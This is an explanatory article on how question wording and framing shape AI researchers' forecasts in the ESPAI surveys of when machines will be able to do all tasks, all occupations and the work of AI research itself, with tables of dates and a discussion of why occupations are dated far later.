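# Question wording and framing effects in surveys on automating AI research

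## Who has been asked when AI research will be automated, and how?

Automating AI research means using machines to do the work of the people who design, train and study AI systems. The prospect draws attention because if AI systems did nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI might speed up the next. Nobody knows when that will be possible, so people ask those who work in the field. The fullest record of their answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with academic co-authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The dates respondents gave differ by decades depending on how the question was worded, so readers need to know who gave a date and what they were shown when they answered.

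### Three rounds of one questionnaire

AI Impacts looks for its experts at conferences, where machine learning researchers mostly publish. For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, it contacted researchers who had published at two of the most prestigious, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2022 it contacted a random half of the people who had published at either conference in 2021, because the team had split its address list with another survey. Of those contacted, 738 people (17%) took part.

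Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the much larger October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added three more conferences and a journal, collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. Adding the new venues hardly changed the main result. Authors from the two original conferences and those from the new venues differed by about a quarter of a year on when machines will outdo people at every task.

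The team first offered $50 to a random twentieth of its list and nothing to another twentieth. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team estimates that respondents spent a median of about 16 minutes on the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views about the dangers of AI.

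A response rate of 15% is not unusually low for a large survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which mailings to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. It also points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, one and a half times the size of ESPAI, with a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample, so a better test is to compare the people who responded with those who didn't. Grace and colleagues did this by looking up what they could find about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the list as a whole, and people in Asia 84% as likely. The shortfall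 in Asia probably makes the survey's dates a little too late, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected machines to match people at all tasks 11 years sooner than the others did. The shortfall in industry matters more for questions about automating AI research, since the companies closest to doing it are in industry.

Grace and colleagues describe their 2,778 respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, and they call the answers one piece of evidence among several. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

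AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In an October 2025 FAQ, it promised the results soon, but that FAQ is the newest post listed on its blog, and no post there reports them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, therefore treats the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

### What the questions say

Two questions cover the automation of all human work. The all-tasks question asks about what the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes a system that needs a person to steer it, and "more cheaply" excludes a machine that outperforms a surgeon at ten times the surgeon's cost. Respondents are also instructed to set aside anything at which a human has an intrinsic advantage, such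 as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Teaching a class therefore counts as a task machines can accomplish if they could do it better and for less money, even if parents would not accept it. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the question ends with the condition that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", so a respondent who expects a world war in the 2030s has to leave it out of the estimate.

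The all-occupations question concerns "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives when that holds for every occupation, so that "machines could be built to carry out the task" in each. The question repeats the jury exception and the reminder about feasibility, which are easy to overlook because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. The wording doesn't require deployment, so the condition could be met while every office and factory was still fully staffed. The 2026 review just mentioned is therefore wrong to say that the estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

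Before the all-occupations question, respondents estimate when each of four occupations will be fully automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. The AI-researcher question is the closest ESPAI has to a question about when AI research will be automated, and the same strict standard applies to it. A machine that made the scientist unnecessary at lower cost would meet that standard, but an assistant that doubled the scientist's output under the scientist's direction would not.

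ESPAI also asks about 39 tasks, including research tasks added in 2023. Two of these are replicating a published machine learning study and turning a one-sentence research question into a paper good enough for a leading conference, both without further human input. Grace and colleagues use a separate threshold for the tasks, counting one as "feasible" once a lab with top resources could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wants to. The definition does not depend on cost or require the system to exist yet.

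Hardly anyone could answer all the questions in 15 minutes, so the software randomly assigned each respondent a subset. Some people got the all-tasks question and others got the block on occupations. In 2023 the all-tasks question drew 1,714 usable answers and the all-occupations question drew 774; the counts for 2022 were 461 and 202. Each respondent also saw four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A news report that compares the two headline dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, is therefore comparing answers from two separate groups of researchers drawn at random from the same pool.

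Respondents skipped few questions, though small groups of this kind have led some critics to think they skipped many. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for one version of the AI-researcher question.

### From three numbers to a curve

For each milestone, the survey collects three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, rather than a single date. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent sees 10%, 50% and 90% and fills in how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years format, the respondent sees three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fills in the probability that the milestone will be reached within each. (The all-tasks question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, which the team kept for consistency.) Respondents are randomly assigned to one format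 and keep it throughout.

Take an invented researcher who meets the all-tasks question in October 2023 in the fixed-probabilities format. She types 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. That gives three points on a graph, at 2028, 2043 and 2073, and nothing in between. To fill the gaps, the analysts fit a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution. It gives the probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived within t years:

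F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The curve starts at zero today and never falls, because the probability that something has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later year. The fit is usually approximate because there are only two numbers to adjust to match three points. For this researcher, k = 1.5 and θ = 16.5 years fit well, giving 10.5%, 51% and 89% at her three dates. The curve also gives probabilities for years she never considered, such as about 25% by 2033 and 70% by 2053.

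If she had received the fixed-years format and held the same beliefs, she would have answered about 25% for 10 years, 51% for 20 and 82% for 40, and the analysts would have recovered the same curve. The survey can check whether real people are that consistent.

A colleague might expect everything to take four times as long, or 20, 80 and 200 years. The analysts combine the two forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year. For 2043, the researcher's curve gives 51% and the colleague's gives 10.5%, so the average is about 31%. The averaged curve reaches 50% in about 2059, a year neither of them named and earlier than 2073, the midpoint of their own 50% years. The same procedure applied to 1,714 people produces the aggregate forecast, the single curve behind the published dates. Other ways of combining the answers would give other dates.

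Before fitting the 2023 data, the team threw out 555 answers that gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. It kept answers of "never" and recorded them as 100 million years.

The aggregate forecast for the all-tasks question passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% figure means that respondents, taken together, gave even odds that the event would happen by 2047 rather than later or never, so it would be wrong to report that "researchers expect the event in 2047". The shaded band that Grace and colleagues draw around the curve shows how precisely the average is known, and can be misread as showing how much respondents agree. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, but their individual forecasts still differed widely.

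### What a framing effect is

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same thing because it is described differently. For example, a shopper may well think better of minced beef labelled "80% lean" than of the same beef labelled "20% fat". Grace and colleagues take the idea from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and they deliberately vary the wording of their questions to detect the effect.

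Asking one person both versions of a question would not work well, since many people would notice and make their answers agree. If each person instead gets one version at random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions on average, and with enough people in each, any difference too large to be luck must come from the questionnaire. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models, and their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other half. The difference was much larger when Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk that AI poses to human survival. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates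 were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'.

Random assignment does not show which feature of a question changed the answers. Comparing the two answer formats isolates the effect of format, because the milestone stays the same. The difference between the all-tasks and all-occupations questions is harder to interpret, because respondents reach the all-occupations question after estimating when several particular jobs will be automated. Also, only the all-tasks question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Grace and colleagues note that the gap between the two would be a framing effect insofar as both describe the same event, and that respondents may not have read them that way.

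### The people inside the companies

The researchers with the closest view of automated AI research work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them have probably answered ESPAI, since company scientists publish at the same conferences, but similar surveys have seldom targeted them. Evidence of their views comes mostly from other sources. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of such companies wrote that the leading firms "believe they could be close to automating AI research". However, the signatories didn't each give a date or probability, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs and universities, which allowed for long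 answers but is too small a sample to estimate a probability curve. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, and in *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report what the staff expect AI to be able to do by 2030, including how much of their own current work. That study compared staff with the American public, so it cannot show how far they differ from academic researchers.

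## How much later do researchers date the automation of all occupations than of all tasks?

In every published round of ESPAI, researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within a few decades. The forecast for all occupations reached 50% much later, by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The table shows the years in which each forecast reaches 10% and 50%.

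| Round | All tasks, 10% | All tasks, 50% | Answers | All occupations, 10% | All occupations, 50% | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

Only the 2016 counts include answers that were later discarded as unusable. Grace and colleagues also give two 2016 dates for occupations, 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the original report of that round, gives the wait as 122 years in the body and rounds it to 120 in the abstract, which probably explains the discrepancy. The 2023 dates are the newest that AI Impacts has posted.

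The gap appears both among researchers who studied in Asia and among those who studied in North America. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put a 50% chance of automation at 30 years for all tasks and 104 years for all occupations. For those who had been undergraduates in North America, the figures were 74 and 169 years. Grace and colleagues treated the 44-year difference between the regions on tasks as a striking result in 2017, but changing the question made a bigger difference within each region, 74 years for the Asian group and 95 for the North American group.

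The date for occupations varies much more than the date for tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, the tasks date moved one year earlier while the occupations date moved 26 years later. In 2023, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 change among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, comparing averages after leaving out the most extreme answers. The wait for a 50% chance had shortened by about 12 years for tasks (confidence interval 8 to 17) and about 38 years for occupations (13 to 62). The fall in the occupations date is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anything from one decade to six. Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the newer venues differed by about six years on occupations but hardly at all on tasks.

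The 69-year figure supports little more precision than "several decades", partly because 2116 is later than any year many of the respondents considered. The fixed-years format stops 50 years out, at 2073, and at least half of the people who answered about occupations in that format gave a probability of 10% or less for that year. Their 50% years come from the fitted curves. The gap also depends heavily on which probability is compared. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the published method on the 2023 data with new code. His tasks curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. His occupations curve reached the same levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843, so the gap grew from 20 years to 63 and then to more than 700. His 50% year for occupations is six years earlier than the published one.

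In the 2022 round, the tasks date was also published first. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first report of the round, gave a date of 2059 for tasks and none for occupations, because the team had not yet analysed those answers. The report warned that 2059 would probably be earlier than an overall estimate from the survey. The occupations date, published later, was more than a century after the tasks date.

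### The answers before any curve

The gap is just as clear in the numbers that respondents entered, so it does not come from the curve-fitting, which has to extend three points over centuries. The next table gives the 2023 answers in the fixed-years format, as Adamczewski tabulates them. The first figure is the median, and the range in brackets leaves out the lowest 15% and the highest 15% of answers.

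| Probability that machines can do it within | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| 40 years | 50% (10–95%) | — |
| 50 years | — | 10% (0–60%) |

The two questions share only the 10-year and 20-year periods. At 20 years, the median is 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The longest period is 40 years for tasks and 50 for occupations. The extra ten years should favour occupations, but their median at 50 years is still a fifth of the median for tasks at 40.

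The answers in the fixed-probabilities format show the same gap:

| Years until the chance reaches | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| 50% | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| 90% | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |

Here the median wait for a 50% chance is 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. The two groups' answers overlap only a little. The median wait for tasks, 20 years, is at the 15th percentile of the answers for occupations. Similarly, in the fixed-years format, the median probability for tasks at 20 years is 30%, which is at the 85th percentile for occupations.

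The published aggregate forecasts give a 10% chance of automating all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037, a gap of ten years. The median estimates of when the chance reaches 10% are 35 years apart, at 5 years for tasks and 40 years for occupations. The gap is smaller in the aggregate forecasts because they average probabilities, and a few people who expect early automation can raise an average a lot. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of automating all occupations within ten years is zero, but the average is 6%. Within 20 years, the median is 2% and the average is 12%. For tasks, the 20-year median and average are closer, at 30% and 35%.

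Averaging the years directly gives a mean wait of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, because a few "never" answers, each entered as 100 million years, dominate the average. The aggregate forecast avoids this problem, since a person who answers "never" contributes a probability close to zero in every year. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent gave, but Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the value chosen in 2023.

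### Why the order is puzzling

The opposite gap would have been easier to understand, because automating all tasks should be at least as hard as automating all occupations, and so should come no sooner. A court interpreter, for example, listens, translates, speaks, prepares for hearings and deals with lawyers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and so they can do the interpreter's job. But machines could in principle take over every occupation and still be worse or more expensive than people at some tasks that nobody is paid to do.

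To put this more exactly, let T be the year in which machines can do every task and O the year in which machines could do every occupation. If the first achievement brings the second with it, then O is never later than T, and for any year t:

P(O ≤ t) ≥ P(T ≤ t)

The probability that all occupations are automatable by a given year, such as 2047, must be at least as high as the probability that all tasks are. But in the 2023 forecasts, the probability for tasks is 50% in 2047, while the probability for occupations is still below 20% and reaches that level only in 2051, by Adamczewski's calculation.

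The inequality assumes that an occupation consists entirely of tasks, so "task" has to include combining the pieces of a job, deciding what to do next and answering for the result. It also assumes that if machines are cheaper at each piece, they are cheaper at the whole job. That could be false if machines were expensive to coordinate, unless coordination counts as another task that machines do more cheaply. Someone who thinks of a task as a short, well-specified exercise can reject the first assumption and date occupations later without contradiction, which is one of several explanations for the later date. The small differences between the two definitions don't help explain the gap, because the definition for occupations requires only that machines "could be built", which if anything is easier to meet.

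One must also allow for the all-tasks question's extra assumption that science continues without major disruption. Let q be the probability that no such disruption happens. The inequality then weakens to:

P(O ≤ t) ≥ q × P(T ≤ t, given no disruption)

With 50% on the right and less than 20% on the left, the 2023 figures fit only if q is below 40%. Respondents would then have to put the chance of a major disruption to science before 2047 at 60% or above, on average. Some may have done so, but a clause that only one of the groups saw seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

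These results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, because each respondent saw only one of the two questions. A person who answered 2% for occupations might have answered 1% for tasks. AI Impacts made the same point about another odd pair of results in the 2022 round. The median respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, while the median in a different group put a 10% chance on the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, but because different people had answered, there was "no logical requirement that their answers cohere". AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance.

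Chance can't explain the gap between the answers for tasks and occupations, because the gap has appeared in all three rounds and the 2023 groups were large. Random assignment rules out a real difference in beliefs of this size between the groups. Averaging cannot create the problem either, because if every person's own probabilities obeyed the inequality, the averages would too. So many respondents must either reject the premise, perhaps without noticing, or give answers that they would have to revise if they saw the other question. ESPAI doesn't put both questions to the same person, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities. The 2017 paper described the questions as "logically similar". Grace and colleagues now call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what explains it.

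A third way of asking gives a date near the one for tasks. The survey team also asked respondents how long they had worked in their own area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance in the area, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. A straight line probably overstates the wait, because 60% of respondents in 2023 said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. But the result only weakly supports the tasks date, because human-level performance in one's own subfield is easier to reach than beating people at everything. Grace and colleagues also point out that no particular share of subfields has to reach human level before machines can do all tasks.

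### Two clusters

The individual answers about all occupations are also spread unusually. Adamczewski used each respondent's fitted curve to find their probability for a given year, then plotted the distribution of those probabilities. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave the automation of all occupations a very low probability and a minority gave it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Most respondents were close to certain it would happen by 2500, but a sizeable group was not, which is why the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The answers for all tasks were skewed in the same way, but less so, and did not split strongly in any year.

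The raw answers show how such a split can arise. Imagine one respondent who always gives the 15th-percentile answer on occupations and another who always gives the 85th. The first gives 10, 20 and 35 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation, and so reaches 90% in 2058. The second gives 100, 200 and 500 years, and does not reach 10% until 2123. In 2080, the first would therefore put the chance above 90% and the second would put it below 10%. On tasks, respondents at the same percentiles would give 2, 7 and 15 years and 20, 50 and 100 years, so both would put the chance at 50% or higher by 2073.

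Some of the split could come from the survey's design, since the aggregate forecast pools two answer formats that tend to produce different dates. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable here and hesitate to call it disagreement. But the two imagined respondents above both used the fixed-probabilities format, and the fixed-years answers also vary widely. For the automation of all occupations within 50 years, at least 15% of people gave a probability of 0% and at least 15% gave 60% or more.

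Forecasts about occupations for the decades around 2100 cluster near the two ends of the probability scale, so their average mainly reflects how many respondents are at each end. If half of a group puts the chance of something at 97% and the other half puts it at 3%, the average is 50%, though nobody thinks the odds are even. The 2116 date, when the average reaches 50%, therefore reflects something closer to a headcount than a shared judgement that the odds are even. A modest change in who answers, or in how they read the question, can move that date by decades.

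## When did the surveyed researchers expect AI research itself to be automated?

Four ESPAI questions ask when machines will be able to do some or all of an AI researcher's work. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do the easiest piece of that work by 2028, but did not reach 50% for the whole job until after 2050.

| What machines would have to do | Standard | 50% year |
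|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | Feasible for a top lab within a year | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | Feasible for a top lab within a year | 2035 |
| Study a given research question and write the paper | Feasible for a top lab within a year | 2042 |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Between 2050 and 2116 |

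In the January 2024 preprint on the survey, Grace and colleagues give waits of 12 years for replication and 19 years for a new paper. They also list fine-tuning among the milestones with at least even odds by 2028. For automating the whole job of AI researcher, they plot a point on a chart but print no year. The chart ranks the milestones by date and places the AI researcher after the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, which has a wait of 27 years, and before the automation of all occupations in 2116.

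### Three pieces of research

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to make it better at something. In the ESPAI version, a machine gets a one-sentence description of the task and no other human help. It has to download an open-source large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and raise its score on a test chosen in advance. The wording sets no minimum for the improvement, so a small gain on an easy test would count.

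A replication has to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, a scheme in which researchers check published results. Anyone replicating a paper already has the method and knows roughly what result to look for, while a new study also requires working out which experiment would be informative. The dates by which the surveyed researchers expected AI to do the two tasks are seven years apart.

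In ESPAI's question about writing a machine learning paper, a person still chooses the research question. Its mathematics question requires the machine to come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them, and to do so "routinely and autonomously". Respondents expected this to take 22 years, compared with 19 for the machine learning paper. Because the mathematics task is more demanding, the three-year difference doesn't show that respondents consider mathematics the harder subject. The machine learning question doesn't specify how often the machine must succeed, so one good paper in ten attempts might be enough, but that success rate would hardly count as doing mathematics "routinely".

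The three machine learning tasks were new in 2023, so they have no earlier dates for comparison.

### From one paper to a whole job

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) warned readers not to conclude that AI research is harder than mathematics from a first-round chart that showed "AI researcher" much later than "math research". "AI researcher" is an occupation, while "math research" is a task. It called the "-er" "all-important" because an occupation called "math researcher" should also come later than the task of math research.

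In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked about "present-day occupations", so respondents were supposed to consider an AI researcher's job as it is now, not what might remain after machines take over the routine parts. That job includes deciding which questions are worth a year's work, abandoning projects that fail, allocating computing time, reviewing papers and training students.

The questions about tasks and occupations also set different standards. Suppose that in 2040 a company has a system that turns research questions into acceptable papers for $300,000 each in computing, while a human scientist could produce a similar paper for $100,000. The task would have counted as feasible in 2039, when the company could have built the system but hadn't yet. The occupation would still not be automatable in 2040, because the system costs three times as much as the scientist. The system would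 also have to do better work than the scientist, and a paper that a conference could accept may be no better than what people already write.

All these differences make the job harder to automate than the task, so it isn't surprising that the job's date is later than 2042. The AI-researcher question combines all the differences, so how much each one matters is unknown. A survey question about when a top lab could build a system that chooses its own research questions would separate the effect of that choice from the effect of cost, but ESPAI has no such question for machine learning.

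ESPAI also doesn't ask when a halfway stage will arrive, in which AI systems do most of the research and a few people direct them. The closest question is about an argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents judge whether this argument is broadly correct, but don't estimate when AI systems will be doing that much of the work. AI Impacts reports that of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 29% considered the argument likely to be correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% considered it unlikely.

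### Later than every task

The date for the AI researcher is odd because it falls after 2047, the date for all tasks. Automating all tasks should automate every occupation, including AI researcher, so the forecast for that job should be at least 50% by 2047, but it doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. The differences between the job and the research tasks don't explain this, because the all-tasks question sets the same strict standard as the job question.

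The date for all occupations breaks the same rule by a wider margin, but there a respondent could be thinking of some obscure job that takes a century to automate. The AI-researcher question is only about the respondents' own job. They might be wrong about how soon machines will be able to do it, but they almost certainly know what it involves.

The anomaly already appeared in the first round. The next table shows the 2016 median answers in both formats, as AI Impacts reports them.

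| | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| All tasks | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (40 years, not 50) |

Respondents expected their own job to be automated much later than the other three. Among those who supplied years, the median wait for a 50% chance of automation was 50 years for the AI researcher and 40 for all tasks, while the medians for a 90% chance were equal. The gap was wider among those who supplied probabilities, whose median chance of automation within 20 years was 1% for the AI researcher and 10% for all tasks.

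The aggregate forecasts for 2016 are further apart than these medians. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by the region where they had been undergraduates. The forecast wait for a 50% chance of automating the AI researcher was 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America, or dates between 2096 and 2140. These forecasts were later than the same region's forecast for all tasks by 79 years for Asia and 50 years for North America.

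The Asian forecasts are also inconsistent with each other, at 104 years for all occupations to become automatable but 109 years for AI researcher, which is one of those occupations. Here the same people answered both questions, a few minutes apart. But there were probably only about 30 of them, and a few skipped answers or badly fitting curves could move a date that far away by five years.

The forecasts for surgeons developed the same problem. In 2016 the aggregate forecast for surgeons reached 50% in 2053, sensibly earlier than the 2061 date for all tasks. By 2023 surgeons came after all tasks on the chart that ranks the milestones. The date for all tasks had moved earlier since 2016, while Grace and colleagues report that the date for surgeons had moved later. So how researchers see their own profession could explain only part of the pattern.

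### A quarter of a century in fourteen months

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it reported that the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher had moved a quarter of a century earlier since the 2022 survey. Since the 2023 date is later than 2050, the 2022 date must have been later than about 2075. AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 round gave no combined forecast for this job and showed only the answers from the fixed-years format. AI researcher is the only one of the four named jobs whose date has moved earlier since 2016, while the other three dates have moved later.

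Grace and colleagues ran the same fixed-probabilities comparison for single jobs as for all tasks and all occupations:

| Milestone | Fall in the wait for a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Job the respondent named as among the last | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |

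The fall in the forecast for the AI researcher is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its interval runs from nine to 35 years. A little over one year of the fall is the time that passed between the surveys. The broader list of conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the rest, because respondents from the original and new venues gave dates less than half a year apart.

Forecasts for narrow tasks changed less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a moderate change of opinion can move a distant date by a quarter of a century. If the forecast probability rises by five percentage points a year, adding ten points to every probability brings the 50% date forward by two years. If it rises by half a point a year, the same ten points bring the date forward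 by 20 years.

### The most skipped question

Grace and colleagues report that 90.3% of the people who saw the fixed-probabilities version of the AI-researcher question answered it, while the other 9.7% skipped it.

Nearly 10% of answers are missing, which is too few to change the result much, whatever those people thought. In the year when the forecast from the people who answered reaches 50%, the forecast for the whole group would be about 45% if everyone who skipped the question had given a probability of zero, and about 55% if they had all given 100%. A difference of five points could still shift the date by a decade if the curve rises by half a point a year, but both cases are extreme.

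It is unknown why people skipped the AI researcher question. In the 2022 questionnaire, it is in the bottom row of a grid with four jobs and twelve boxes, and some people may have given up before they reached it. But the fixed-years version has the same grid, and fewer people skipped the question there. Some respondents may also have doubted that the job would ever be automatable. In the fixed-years format they could type 0%, but in the fixed-probabilities format they had to enter a number of years or think of writing "never". If that is the reason, the missing answers would mostly have been late ones, and including them would have made the forecast for the AI researcher even later relative to the one for all tasks.

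### Which job would be among the last?

Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents named in 2023 as likely to be among the last into the categories of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. These were the five largest groups:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 |
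| Management | 49 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 |

The largest group contains the respondents' own profession, and the next largest consists of other scientists. This fits the late date for the AI researcher and suggests that a fair number of respondents expect research to be automated later than most other work. They were a minority, however, since 91 is about an eighth of the 774 usable answers to the next question, which asked about all occupations.

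The counts don't show how many people wrote "AI researcher", because the category also includes software developers, statisticians, mathematicians and people who look after computer networks. Respondents had also just estimated a date for automating the AI researcher's job, so it was fresh in their minds when they had to think of an example. And people may see difficulties in their own work that they overlook in other people's. Only AI researchers answered this question in ESPAI, so the results don't show whether their answers reflect insight into the job or a bias in its favour.

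The 2016 dates suggest that the typical respondent had a job other than AI researcher in mind. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 50% chance of being automatable was 100 years for the job respondents had named themselves, twice as long as for AI researcher. The median for all occupations was only 90 years, even though all occupations can't be automatable before one of them is. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the median for all occupations would have been at least as long as the median for the named job. Only about 50 people answered in that format, so a few careless or missing answers could explain the discrepancy.

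## Why do tasks and occupations draw such different dates?

Nobody has established why the surveyed researchers date the automation of all occupations so much later than the automation of all tasks. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested four possible reasons. Respondents might expect a disruption to science that they were told to ignore in only one of the questions. Thinking through particular jobs might have changed their general expectations. They might have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they might have estimated when machines would actually replace workers, although they were asked about feasibility. The last two ideas came from the team's experience of testing its questions. In the October 2025 journal version, the team left those two out and wrote only that respondents may think of tasks and occupations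 as less closely connected.

No published round of ESPAI varied any of these features on its own, so the evidence comes from answers to neighbouring questions and from other surveys with different wordings.

### The assumption that science continues

Only the all-tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who expects a disruption could therefore give an early date for tasks and a late one for occupations.

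The expectation that science will be disrupted would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap. If q is the chance that science goes undisrupted, the probability for all occupations should be at least q times the probability for all tasks. In 2023, the median probabilities of automation within 20 years were 2% for all occupations and 30% for all tasks, so q can be at most 2/30, or about 7%. Respondents would therefore have to see at least a 93% chance of a major disruption by 2043. If some automation went ahead despite the disruption, q would have to be even lower.

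The two medians come from different people, but this calculation treats them as one person's beliefs. Averages are safer to use here, because two large random groups with the same beliefs should have nearly the same average. The next table repeats the calculation with the average answers that Adamczewski tabulates.

| Period | Average for all tasks | Average for all occupations | Highest possible q |
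|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 35% |
| 40 years (50 for occupations) | 54.6% | 24.7% | 45% |

The averages allow a much higher q than the medians do, but respondents would still have to see at least a two-thirds chance of a major disruption within ten years of 2023. (Strictly, this is a weighted average in which people who expect early automation count for more.)

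The last column also rises over time, though the extra ten years in the occupations question account for some of the rise in the last row. If disruption alone caused the gap and stopped automation for good, the column would fall, because it would show the chance that science had gone undisrupted so far. With a steady risk, a one-third chance of getting through the first decade would become one-ninth after two decades and about 1% after four.

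Answers about single jobs are further evidence against this explanation. The question about retail salespeople also lacks the assumption about science, and it went to the same people as the all-occupations question. Among those who gave probabilities in 2023, the median chance that machines would be able to do the job was 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. Someone nearly certain that science will break down before 2043 could hardly give those answers, unless they expected almost all of the progress in automating retail sales to come first. The answers about all occupations don't suggest a permanent breakdown either, since the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave a 90% chance within 100 years.

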